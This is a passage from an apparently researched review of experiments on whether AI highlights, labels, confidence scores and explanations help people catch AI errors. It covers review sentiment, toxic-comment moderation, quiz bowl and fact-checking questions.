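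It is not clear evidence against highlights, though, because no group saw the label without them, so the label alone might have caused the whole effect. The comparison by Bansal and colleagues isolates the effect of the highlights but doesn't test the split. Schmidt and Biessmann's comparison does, but it can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the label. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that a label with one-sided highlights leads people to accept some errors they would have caught on their own. It is uncertain how many of those errors are due to the highlights.

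Schmidt and Biessmann also split the reviews into two halves by how certain the model was. With the AI's help, people became more accurate on the half where the model was more certain and less accurate on the other half, even though one of the groups could see the confidence score. A low score may be a good warning, but it helps only if people act on it.

Risk-averse workers increased their agreement with the AI most, particularly when they saw highlights without a confidence score. The score seems to have made them a little more cautious. The study measured risk aversion before the workers judged the reviews, by having them choose repeatedly between a safe payment of 25 cents and a lottery.

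### Seeing the label before reading

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one receives. Participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues saw the AI's label before forming an opinion, and the highlights appeared directly on the text they were about to read. The researchers acknowledge that this made independent reasoning almost impossible.

The researchers see signs of anchoring in participants' written accounts. On the review tasks, participants more often described starting from the AI's recommendation, while on the LSAT questions they more often used it to check an answer they had already reached. The LSAT screen kept all of the AI's information in a separate panel on the right, which may have encouraged people to think before looking at it. But an LSAT question took about a minute, much longer than a review, so the layout may not be the main reason.

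Anchoring on the label can't by itself explain the effect of the highlights, because the comparison group also saw the label first. For anchoring to explain it, highlights would have to make the anchor stronger, for instance by steering people to the supporting sentences before they had read the others. An experimenter could test this by asking participants for a first answer on the plain text and only then showing the label, with highlights for half of them. Bansal and colleagues recommend trying such designs, but note that they may lose the time savings, since people would first do the whole task themselves.

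Berger and colleagues used the existing data to estimate how well people and AI would do if they judged the reviews separately. In their procedure, a label stands if the AI and one unaided person agree on it. If they disagree, a second unaided person decides. On book reviews, this was about 2 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's label and confidence score. On beer reviews, the advantage was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The procedure needs a second person for 22% of the book reviews and 30% of the beer reviews, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human judgement.

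The independent readers did not catch more of the AI's errors either. Across ten datasets, including reviews, medical images and deepfake videos, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, because a wrong label is accepted if either of the two people agrees with it. It made up for this by being about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right.

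The same figures are also a rough measure of how much AI advice influences people. Compared with people working alone, those who saw the AI's advice were about 5 points less accurate when it was wrong and about 5 points more accurate when it was right. In several of these datasets, people answered before seeing the AI's advice, so it can evidently sway people who have already given an answer.

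## Toxic comments: highlights and the text left unmarked

Unlike a beer review, a comment that the AI labels "not toxic" often has no highlights, even if it contains an insult that the AI missed. The experiment by Carton and colleagues is the best evidence on how people treat this unhighlighted text.

### The task

In the experiment, 480 crowdworkers each read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and guessed what share of other people would find each comment toxic. They chose from four bands: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. The AI's label was also one of these bands. The right answers came from a separate group of 108 workers, half of whom had rated each comment. Their ratings gave a subjective question an outside standard. The four bands made the task harder than a yes-or-no question, which left more room for the AI to help.

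On ordinary comments from the same collection, the model picks the right band 86% of the time, so a person checking 48 of them would see about seven errors. Carton and colleagues wanted many more, to give people enough mistakes to overturn. Like Bansal and colleagues, they wanted a task in which people could not do well just by accepting every label. So they chose equal numbers of comments from each band, with the model wrong on half of them according to the collection's original ratings.

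Some of these errors might have been due to bad ratings, since as few as ten workers had originally rated each comment. That was one reason for collecting new ratings. But against the new ratings, the model looked even worse, with only 37.5% of its labels right. This can happen because when new ratings move a comment to another band, they make a right label wrong but usually don't make a wrong label right.

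Participants earned five cents for each right guess. Someone who copied the model every time would have earned a bonus of 90 cents, compared with about $1.31 for the average person working alone.

The instructions warned that the model was "not entirely reliable". Carton and colleagues think its many errors probably made participants more sceptical than they would be of a typical classifier, so people might accept more labels in everyday use. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the overall acceptance rates, since all groups judged the same comments.

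| What participants saw with the comment | Right band | Same band as the model | Guess too low | Guess too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Model's label | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Label and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
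| Label and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Carton and colleagues call the two kinds of error "false negatives" and "false positives". In every row, these two figures and the share of correct guesses add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must be the shares of all guesses that were too low and too high. A "false negative" here can be a fairly small error, such as guessing 50% to 75% when the answer was over 75%.

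### The label and the highlights

Showing people the model's label raised their agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%, a highly significant increase. Adding highlights left agreement at 53.3% and accuracy at 52%. With the label shown, people did better on comments the model got right and worse on those it got wrong, and highlights did not significantly change this.

Any gap between people's average accuracy and their average agreement with the model must come from comments the model got wrong, because agreeing with the model when it was right also meant being right. On the comments it got wrong, people working alone chose the right band more often than the model's band, by about 18 percentage points. When people could see the model's label, they chose its wrong band more often than the right one by one or two points, with or without highlights.

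This experiment therefore does not show that highlights cause over-reliance. People did agree with wrong labels more often than they would have using only their own judgement, but the displayed label caused that. On the beer reviews, by contrast, people accepted more wrong labels when highlights were added to the label. The toxicity experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a small effect of highlights.

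The steady average also combines two opposite changes. Highlights made people less likely to agree with the model when it rated a comment toxic and more likely to agree when it rated one not toxic. Comments rated toxic had highlighted words that people could dispute, while those rated not toxic usually had none. Carton and colleagues did not report a significance test for this split, but it fits the errors people made.

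### Unmarked insults

Highlights had the clearest effect when people saw them without the model's label. Underestimates rose from 27.6% to 35.3% of guesses, and overestimates fell from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were significant. Over 48 comments, that is between three and four more underestimates and about two fewer overestimates. The resulting drop in accuracy was not significant.

Carton and colleagues call the extra underestimates mistakes of omission. They suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and paid too little attention to the rest. For example, a classifier could easily leave all of this invented comment unmarked, because no single word in it is rude: "Thanks for your edits. Next time, maybe ask someone who finished school to check them." A reader used to red marks may see none and move on without working out what the second sentence means, as someone reading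 without highlights would have to.

A lack of highlights is weak evidence that a comment is harmless, because these models highlight few words overall. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) used a newer model that also selects words before classifying. It highlighted 15% of the words in comments it labelled toxic and 2% in the others. An insulting comment that the model misses therefore looks almost the same as a harmless one, with few or no words highlighted.

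The guesses may also have been lower because seeing so many comments with little or no red made the whole set seem milder. Participants don't seem to have worked out the model's rating of each comment from the marks, since highlights alone barely changed how often they chose the model's band. Whatever the reason, a moderation team that already misses too much should be wary of such highlights. When people could also see the model's label, highlights shifted the errors in the same direction, but the changes were smaller and not significant.

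The only clear benefit of highlights was speed. Showing the model's label on its own increased the average time per comment from 10.2 to 11.9 seconds, presumably because people had to reconcile the label with their own opinion. Highlights brought the time back down to 10.0 seconds. When Carton and colleagues excluded 22 unusually inaccurate participants, the time saved by highlights was still significant, but the delay caused by the label fell just short of significance.

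The type of highlighting made no significant difference either. Full highlights covered everything the model had selected as toxic, partial highlights covered only the most telling passage, and keyword highlights came from a simple list of word weights. This was a fairly weak test, since the model rated about half of the comments as not toxic and all three versions left those nearly blank. Still, the word list seems to have worked about as well as a neural network. None of the versions marked friendly or harmless words, or used different shades for weaker and stronger evidence.

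### Explaining what a comment implies

Carton and colleagues suspect that offensive words are easy to find but that it is hard to predict how people will take them. BiasX, a system from Zhang and colleagues, is meant to help with this by stating what a post implies. If a post tells a woman to let one of the boys carry something heavy, for instance, BiasX names women as the target and states the implication that they are physically weak. For a harmless post with a swear word, it might output "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

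Zhang and colleagues asked 454 crowdworkers to judge 30 posts by choosing from four options, ranging from allowing a post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. Two of the researchers wrote one set of statements, and the language model GPT-3.5 wrote another.

| Help shown | All posts | Subtly toxic | Harmless but toxic-looking | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
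| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Target group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Machine-written statement | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Expert-written statement | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The expert-written statements helped with both kinds of difficult post. The machine-written ones slightly improved accuracy on subtly toxic posts but reduced it by about the same amount on harmless ones, so overall accuracy did not change. People took a median of about 15 seconds per post with written statements, up from 10.6 seconds without help. They took nearly as long when shown only the target group, and more of them found this mentally demanding.

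GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. One that it got wrong was a joke that in Alabama, a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5 said the joke was about two unrelated websites, and missed the stereotype about people marrying their relatives. Only 39.8% of the people who read this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no help. Evidently, a plausible but wrong explanation can lead people to miss an insult, just as leaving the text unmarked can. GPT-4 later explained eight of the ten posts correctly, and current models would probably do better.

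The expert-written statements were always right and practically gave away whether the post was toxic, so the gain from them isn't evidence that people can catch an AI's errors. Participants did not simply copy these statements, since they were right only 80.4% of the time when the four options are reduced to toxic and not toxic. With the machine-written statements, which were right 83.3% of the time, participants were right 77.4% of the time and would have done better by always following them.

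In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write hints about what an existing label is likely to miss. Their 232 participants judged whether a chatbot's last reply was toxic, and always saw a label from one demographic group of human annotators. The right answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. Each hint gave a short excerpt, the name of a pattern such as "promotes violence", and a one-sentence explanation. Participants were right 60.9% of the time with these hints, 49.8% without a hint, and 48.2% when the only addition was a second label from an AI.

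That is a large improvement, but it starts from chance accuracy. Across the whole dataset, the existing label matches the majority verdict about 85% of the time. Unless the selected conversations were unusually difficult, participants in every group would have done far better by accepting the label they were shown.

### Tagged phrases

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) got a better result from highlights. They asked 100 online workers to decide whether posts were hate speech, using several displays. In one, software highlighted phrases that expressed the writer's intent, such as a threat or an insulting comparison. People were right 79% of the time with these highlights, 67% with none, and 66% with randomly chosen highlights. They were right 71% of the time when they saw the model's confidence score, a rare case of highlights doing better than a score.

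The tasks were quite different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Carton and colleagues. Five senior moderators chose the posts, and at least four had to agree on each one, so there were probably few of the borderline cases that Carton and colleagues deliberately included. Participants also had only two options. A highlighted threat is almost enough to identify a post as hate speech, but it could not show whether 40% or 60% of people would object, which was the question in Carton and colleagues' study. Carvallo and colleagues did not report separate results for posts the software misclassified, so some of the improvement may have come from people following good advice. People also took longer with highlights, at 33 seconds per decision compared with 27 without any.

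Professional moderators did save time with a similar design. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts alone, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and another "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

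The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. The policy rule saved no time, and 12% of the moderators said they had ignored it completely. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags, thirteen showed no clear change, and three became slower. All three had started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

Accuracy did not change significantly. To make the test realistic, Calabrese and colleagues had included harmless posts presented as violations (10%) and hateful posts with a wrong explanation (another 10%). Accuracy held up on these posts too, so there is no sign that the tags made professionals careless. But the tags were much better than software could produce at the time, because they came from human annotations that the researchers had corrected. The experiment also presented every post as a suspected violation,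 so the moderators never had to find an insult in a post that the AI had passed as harmless, which is where the crowdworkers went wrong.

### Arguments for and against

An interface can also present several possible labels instead of recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people in Germany reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and had to choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggestion with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. A third had no help. Everyone with AI help dealt with two illegal posts, and the AI was wrong about one of them.

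When the AI was wrong, 46% of people chose the right law with the single suggestion and 74% with the arguments. The difference was largest when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as confusing incitement with hate speech. When the AI was right, people were faster and slightly more accurate with the single suggestion (86.7% against 82.0%). The accuracy difference was not significant, but Sekwenz and colleagues could not rule out a real difference.

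If it was, the better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. With the figures above, the arguments work better only if the AI is wrong on more than about one post in seven. An experiment in which it is wrong half the time will make them look better than they would with a more reliable model. The interface also differed from highlights in many ways, so the result supports showing several possibilities but provides little evidence about marking words.

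### Rules for when to trust the model

Checking every comment takes a lot of work, however good the display is, so Lai and colleagues asked people to decide in advance which of a model's labels to trust. Their 240 crowdworkers searched through thousands of comments and wrote at least ten keyword rules each. Such a rule reports a comment if it contains a certain word and the model also labels it toxic. A comparison group worked without a model, and their rules reported every comment containing the word.

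The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that really are toxic. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a common source of false alarms. On average, 38% of the tweets that a classifier rated as most hateful were offensive but did not target a protected group.

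The crowdworkers' rules made the model significantly more precise on comments from Wikipedia, where it had been trained, and Reddit, where it had not. The rules also did better than those written without a model on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there.

Some participants saw highlights in the comments while writing their rules, but their rules were no better than those of people who saw only the model's labels. Others also got a list of the 15 words that the model highlighted most often. They wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their rules were less precise as a set. Lai and colleagues suggest that the list led people to choose words that appeared in many comments but weren't reliable signs of toxicity. The list included a common swear word that was a good sign of a personal attack on Wikipedia, but that Reddit users also put in friendly comments.

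People who write such rules can check the model's labels on many comments before the system reports anything, which makes false alarms easier to prevent. But the rules apply only to comments the model labels toxic, so an insult it fails to recognise goes unreported even if it contains one of the chosen words.

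## Quiz bowl: highlights under time pressure

The people who judged reviews and comments could read the whole text before deciding. Quiz bowl players get a question word by word and have to decide when to answer, because the first player to interrupt with the right answer wins the points.

*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a question about an opera. The first clue is obscure: at the premiere, the librettist played a character who asks for a glass of wine as his dying wish. Later clues mention a man with a padlock on his mouth and a hero called Tamino. The last one asks for the Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. Almost anyone who has heard of *The Magic Flute* can answer by then, but an opera lover may have won the question several sentences earlier. The average player on a popular practice site interrupted after 65% of the question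 and was right about 60% of the time.

A right answer earns ten points, and a wrong interruption costs five. If a player's answer has a probability p of being right, interrupting earns on average

10p − 5(1 − p)

points, which is more than zero when p is above one third. But each player gets only one try. After a wrong answer, the opponent can wait for the easy clues at the end and will often collect ten points. If those ten points also count as a loss, interrupting pays only when p is above 60%. Waiting is risky too, since the opponent may answer first.

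With a computer teammate, the player also has to estimate p for the computer's guess within seconds, while new clues keep arriving. Highlights might make that estimate more accurate, or they might just make the player answer sooner.

### Eight combinations of help

In Feng and Boyd-Graber's first experiment, the computer, which worked like a search engine, updated its guess every four words. Players could get three kinds of help:

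- a list of the computer's top ten guesses, with their scores
- evidence, meaning excerpts from the texts the search had found, under the name of the top guess
- highlights in the question, and in the evidence too if that was visible

The software randomly switched each kind of help on or off for every player and question. This gave eight combinations, including no help, and each player was meant to see all eight about equally often.

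The scores in the list measured how well a text matched the question, not confidence in percent. In one example, the Congo River scored 0.1987 and the runner-up, the Zambezi, scored 0.1121. Players had to learn that a wide gap like this one suggested a reliable guess.

When highlights appeared without the other two kinds of help, players saw the marked words but not the guess those words supported. Highlights alone helped less here than in Schmidt and Biessmann's film reviews, where the marked words made the label obvious, because quiz bowl players needed background knowledge to connect the marked words to an answer. For example, "Kisangani" suggests the Congo River only to a player who knows where Kisangani is.

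Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts, who were quiz bowl enthusiasts from an online forum, and 40 novices from Mechanical Turk. They excluded people who had answered very few questions, which left 30 experts with 1,983 answers and 30 novices with 600. Nobody in the quiz bowl community had seen the 160 questions before. Seven experts finished all of them, while most novices stopped at the required 20.

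The experts also played live against one another, and two rivals usually saw different kinds of help on the same question. The novices played without opponents because the game was already hard enough for them. Any difference between the groups may therefore come from competition as well as skill.

### Highlights for experts, evidence for novices

Some players know more than others, and some questions are harder. To separate the effect of the help from these differences, Feng and Boyd-Graber used regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of several factors at once. For each group, they fitted a linear model that predicted whether an answer was right from the player, the question, the combination of help, and how much of the question had appeared when the player interrupted. For experts, the model also included the number of rivals and the accuracy of the best one.

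Highlights were the most useful single kind of help for experts. Experts did better with highlights and evidence together than the separate effects would predict. Novices gained most from evidence, and adding highlights to it did not help them further. When novices saw evidence and the list of guesses together, they did worse than the separate effects would predict, perhaps because there was too much to read.

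Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they have time to look away from the question at the evidence. This could explain why the combination worked better for them, but not why evidence alone helped novices more than any other single aid. A simpler explanation is that novices often had no answer in mind. Highlighted words in a question do little to help someone who doesn't recognise them, while the evidence panel supplied a name and a text to compare with the question.

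For experts, highlights were also more useful than the list of guesses with scores, whereas in the review experiments they added little to a confidence score. But a raw search score is harder to interpret than "64%", so highlights were compared with a weaker form of help here. Feng and Boyd-Graber reported no significance tests for these rankings either, and 600 answers are few for a model that estimates the effects of 30 novices, 160 questions and eight combinations.

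Because the regression compares answers given at the same point in the question, it also leaves out the mistakes people make when highlights lead them to answer earlier.

### Novices in a hurry

In a separate analysis of timing, Feng and Boyd-Graber found that novices without help waited much longer than experts before interrupting. With help, novices interrupted at about the same point as experts but were right less often. Highlights sped up both groups more than any other kind of help.

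Some of this speed was useful, because novices also gave more of their right answers early. But they took too many risks near the start of a question, when the computer had only a few difficult clues to work with. With the computer's help, experts did not answer noticeably more aggressively, although they too gave more right answers early. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that experts ignored the computer's bad suggestions, while novices trusted it too much.

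The results show haste more directly than over-reliance, because Feng and Boyd-Graber reported whether players were right but not how often they accepted the computer's right and wrong guesses. A novice who interrupted early with a wrong answer may have copied the computer, or the highlights may have encouraged them to try an idea of their own. The researchers also didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't tell how closely players looked at each kind of help.

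### Thoreau and Copernicus

One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax to support the Mexican-American War. The computer found a text about Henry David Thoreau, the author of *Civil Disobedience*, which said that he had refused to pay the tax because he opposed the war and slavery. The words "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" were highlighted in both the question and the text. Here the matching words described the same event, and a player could confirm this quickly. Three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point. Among the experts without it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through the question.

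Another question described a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed evidence that this preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". That fits the question, since Osiander wrote the preface. But three experts who saw the evidence rejected the guess and gave wrong answers before the halfway point. Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the confusing "not". The highlights may have made this worse by drawing attention to "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" but not to "Osiander", which would have explained the "not".

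On the Copernicus question, the three experts relied too little on the computer. With more time, they would probably have worked out what the sentence meant. Only three experts saw the evidence in each example, so the two questions illustrate how the help can work or fail, but not how often.

### Right and wrong AI answers in a later tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports people's reliance on AI separately for right and wrong AI answers. The study used quiz bowl bonus questions, which a team answers together without rivals interrupting. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, with confidence scores and written explanations, before giving a final answer.

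The AI systems helped teams raise their accuracy from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final ones. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and kept a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where an AI could have corrected it.

These averages are low partly because most of the decisions were easy. In 604 of the 666 cases that Gor and colleagues used to calculate over-reliance, at least one AI agreed with the team's right answer. In the other 62, neither AI agreed, and teams gave up their right answer 12.9% of the time. Teams were also much more likely to keep a wrong answer if one AI shared it. They kept it 64.5% of the time even though the other AI had the right answer, but there were only 31 such cases.

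Gor and colleagues found that players tended to choose written explanations that contained quotation marks or shared many words with the question, though neither feature was a good sign that the answer was right. Highlights on matching words could mislead players in the same way, but the study did not test highlights. Players also chose explanations more often when they cited specific clues as evidence, and these explanations were more often right. This correlation does not prove that the citations themselves persuaded anyone.

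The tournament also included ordinary questions, on which the AI systems could interrupt by themselves. When they did, they were wrong 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the human players. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" and a confidence score of 90%, but the answer was Christ. The team immediately asked to mute that AI for the rest of the game.

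### Choosing the help for each question

If experts and novices benefit from different help, the best help might also differ between two experts, or between two questions for the same expert. In their 2022 experiment, Feng and Boyd-Graber therefore used a program called a selector to choose a display for each player and question. The selector learned from each player's results, whereas other adaptive designs switch the display at a fixed confidence threshold.

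The computer's current guess was now always visible. The selector could add the next-best guesses with their scores, similar old questions as evidence, and highlights. It could also turn on a new aid, Autopilot, which coloured the guess red to recommend interrupting. Autopilot did this when the normalised scores of the top two guesses differed by more than 0.05.

There were five possible arrangements of evidence and highlights. The selector could combine each of them with the list of guesses, with Autopilot, with both or with neither, which makes 20 displays. It worked as follows:

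1. It described the situation with a list of numbers. These covered the computer's guess (such as its lead over the runner-up), the player (such as past accuracy and speed), the display (such as the share of words highlighted) and the text of the question.
2. It predicted the player's score with each of the 20 displays.
3. It added a bonus for displays whose effect was still uncertain, and chose the display with the highest total. The player kept this display until the question ended.
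4. It used the player's actual score to improve the prediction for the display it had chosen.

The score in steps 2 and 4 was "expected wins", a measure from Rodriguez and colleagues that estimates the chance of beating a typical opponent to the answer. A right answer halfway through the question scores 0.3, and one at the end scores 0.05.

This measure scores a wrong answer as zero, so it favours hasty players much more than the game itself does. Suppose a player has a one-in-six chance of being right halfway through. Guessing then is worth 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 expected wins, as much as a certain right answer at the end. Under the normal rules, the same guess would lose 2.5 points on average. A selector that maximises expected wins may therefore favour displays that encourage risky early guesses.

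### How LinUCB learns

If the selector always chose the display with the best results so far, it might never find a better one, but constant experimenting would give the player many poor displays. Statisticians call this a bandit problem because it resembles a gambler's task of finding the best of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", by playing them.

Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed it to choose news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. In its basic form, it picks the option a with the highest value of

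xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

For the quiz, x is the list of numbers from step 1, and θₐ contains the weights the selector has learned for display a. The first term is the predicted score. The second is the bonus, which shrinks as the selector collects results for that display in similar situations, and α scales the bonus.

The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the selector has used display a. It starts as the identity matrix, and the vector bₐ starts at zero. After each use of the display, the algorithm adds xxᵀ to Aₐ and the player's score times x to bₐ. The weights are θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. The algorithm updates only the chosen display's records, because nobody knows how the player would have done with another display.

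The calculation is easy to follow if x is just the number 1. Aₐ is then one more than the number of times the selector has used the display. The predicted score is the display's total score divided by Aₐ, and the bonus is α/√Aₐ. Here is an invented example with two displays and α = 0.3:

| Display | Times used | Total score | Predicted score | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 8 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
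| Evidence | 3 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Highlights have the better predicted score, but the selector chooses evidence because it has fewer results for evidence. If the player then gets the question wrong, the predicted score for evidence falls to 1.08 ÷ 5 = 0.22 and its bonus falls to 0.13. These now add up to 0.35, so the selector chooses highlights for the next question.

With more numbers in x, the selector can choose a display based on the situation. For example, it might learn that a certain player does better with evidence when the computer's top two guesses are close, and with highlights when they are far apart.

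### Results with the selector

Twenty experts played 144 new questions in a live tournament, and twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber randomly assigned each person to one condition for the whole game. Some players got displays chosen by the selector, and others got a random display for each question, all the help at once, or only Autopilot. Some crowdworkers saw only the computer's guess, a condition left out for the experts, who had signed up to try explanations. The researchers also calculated how the computer would have scored by following Autopilot without a human.

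In both groups, players with the selector had the highest average score of all the assisted players. Experts with the selector also beat the computer playing alone, and their lead over experts who saw all the help grew as the game went on. Crowdworkers with the selector only roughly matched the computer and scored slightly higher than those who saw all the help. Crowdworkers who saw only the guess did far worse than the computer.

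Players who saw only the Autopilot display scored lower than the computer, which followed the same advice. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as a sign that people did not follow the computer blindly, and that the better results with other displays reflect real cooperation. The lower score does show that players didn't copy the computer exactly, but they would have scored higher if they had. Some probably rejected good advice, and even a player who always followed it would have lost a little time reacting to the colour and typing the answer.

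The computer was also weak by current standards. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, the same type of model answered about 9% of championship questions correctly after the first sentence and about 49% at the end. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, places a May 2019 match in the last days when people could still beat computers at the game. An expert with a selector would find it much harder to improve on a current model.

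### Few players and few questions

If Feng and Boyd-Graber divided the participants evenly, each condition had only five experts or four crowdworkers, so one unusually good player could have put a group in first place. Playing 144 questions makes each expert's average more precise, but it doesn't make five experts representative of all experts. Feng and Boyd-Graber reported no significance test for the differences between conditions. The results are promising but don't establish that a selector works better than showing all the help.

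The selector also had little data to learn from. If it showed 20 displays equally often, each would appear about seven times in an expert's game and three times in a crowdworker's. By contrast, Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records of more than 33 million visits to Yahoo's front page.

For the experts, the selector at first favoured the list of guesses. It took about 60 questions to settle on showing highlights in the question most often, followed by evidence and then the list. The crowdworkers' game ended after 60 questions, which may be why the selector helped them so little.

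This order matches the experts' results in the first experiment, and Feng and Boyd-Graber see it as confirmation. The agreement is encouraging because the second experiment had different players, questions and highlighting software. But players also answered earlier with highlights than with any other kind of help, and expected wins increase with early answers and barely decrease with wrong ones. The selector may have favoured highlights because they made players faster, without making them any better at recognising a wrong guess.

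Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tested a similar idea without time pressure. Fifty people each answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Two methods decided when to show a language model's answer. One used LinUCB, and the other used the results of similar earlier questions. Neither improved on always showing the answer, because most people did better when they saw it.

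The selectors did help in a second task, in which people sorted pictures of animals. Bhatt and colleagues had blurred or otherwise corrupted some pictures so that the best kind of help depended on the animal. A selector can evidently learn from 100 decisions if the best kind of help varies a lot from case to case.

It isn't clear that the best kind of help varies that much in quiz bowl. If highlights are usually the best help for experts, always showing the guess with highlights might work as well as the selector, without needing 60 questions first. The 2022 experiment did not test this.

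## Question answering and contracts: highlights as evidence to check

Quiz bowl players have seconds to decide whether a few highlighted words fit an answer. People who look up a fact or check a contract usually have more time, and sometimes the highlighted text alone is enough to answer the question.

Fok and Weld compare two cases. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in an encyclopaedia that says so. A reader who trusts the encyclopaedia can accept the answer without reading anything else. In the second, the AI labels a film review positive and highlights a passage praising the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so a careful reader has to read all of it, as with the invented beer review.

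In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Whether it faithfully reports how the model reached that answer matters much less for a single decision. They compare the cases where explanations help to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. If an AI does the search, a person can check the result by looking at each link once.

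Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by this standard. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, including the first quiz bowl experiment, and all five achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not achieve it, and in the remaining three, people achieved it with the AI's recommendation and confidence score, without any explanation. The split is clean enough to be suspect, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted the studies. Also, one of the five successes, a study of question answering, never measured how people would do without the AI.

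### Evidence from Wikipedia

*Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports the final results of the experiment in which people accepted or rejected answers to factual questions. That experiment is still the best evidence that showing people a piece of text can help them catch an AI's errors.

The system first divided Wikipedia into short passages and converted the question and each passage into lists of numbers. It scored the match between a question q and a passage p as the product E(q)ᵀE′(p), where E and E′ are the networks that produce the two lists. Another network then picked a phrase of a few words from the best-matching passages as the answer. The evidence was either the sentence containing that phrase or the whole passage around it. For example, when asked how many seasons the series *Marco Polo* had, the system answered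 "two" with 41% confidence and gave a sentence about Netflix cancelling the series after two seasons.

González and colleagues hired 75 crowdworkers for each of seven versions. The questions were real Google searches. Because half of the system's answers were wrong, a person who accepted all 40 would have scored 50%.

| What people got | Form | Right decisions | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
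| Answer only | Spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 |
| Answer and confidence score | Spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| The same plus an evidence sentence | Spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 |
| The same plus a hand-written summary | Spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 |
| The same plus an evidence paragraph | Spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 |
| The same plus an evidence sentence | On screen | 74.7% | 10.4 |
| The same plus an evidence paragraph | On screen | 77.6% | 16.1 |

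People who heard only the answer and confidence score accepted 40% of the wrong answers. When people could also read evidence on screen, they accepted 32% with a sentence of evidence and 30% with a paragraph. Because half of the answers were right, the figures also imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to about 81% with a sentence and 85% with a paragraph. Since the evidence lowered acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones, it would help however often the system was wrong. On beer reviews, highlights had raised both rates.

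But the fall from 40% to 30% mixes the effect of the evidence with the effect of reading instead of listening, because nobody saw the answer and confidence score on screen without evidence. The spoken evidence sentence allows a fairer comparison. It significantly raised accuracy, from 68.1% to 75.6%, and significantly lowered the acceptance of wrong answers, from 40% to 34%. The spoken paragraph did not do significantly better than the confidence score alone, probably because half a minute or more of speech is hard to remember.

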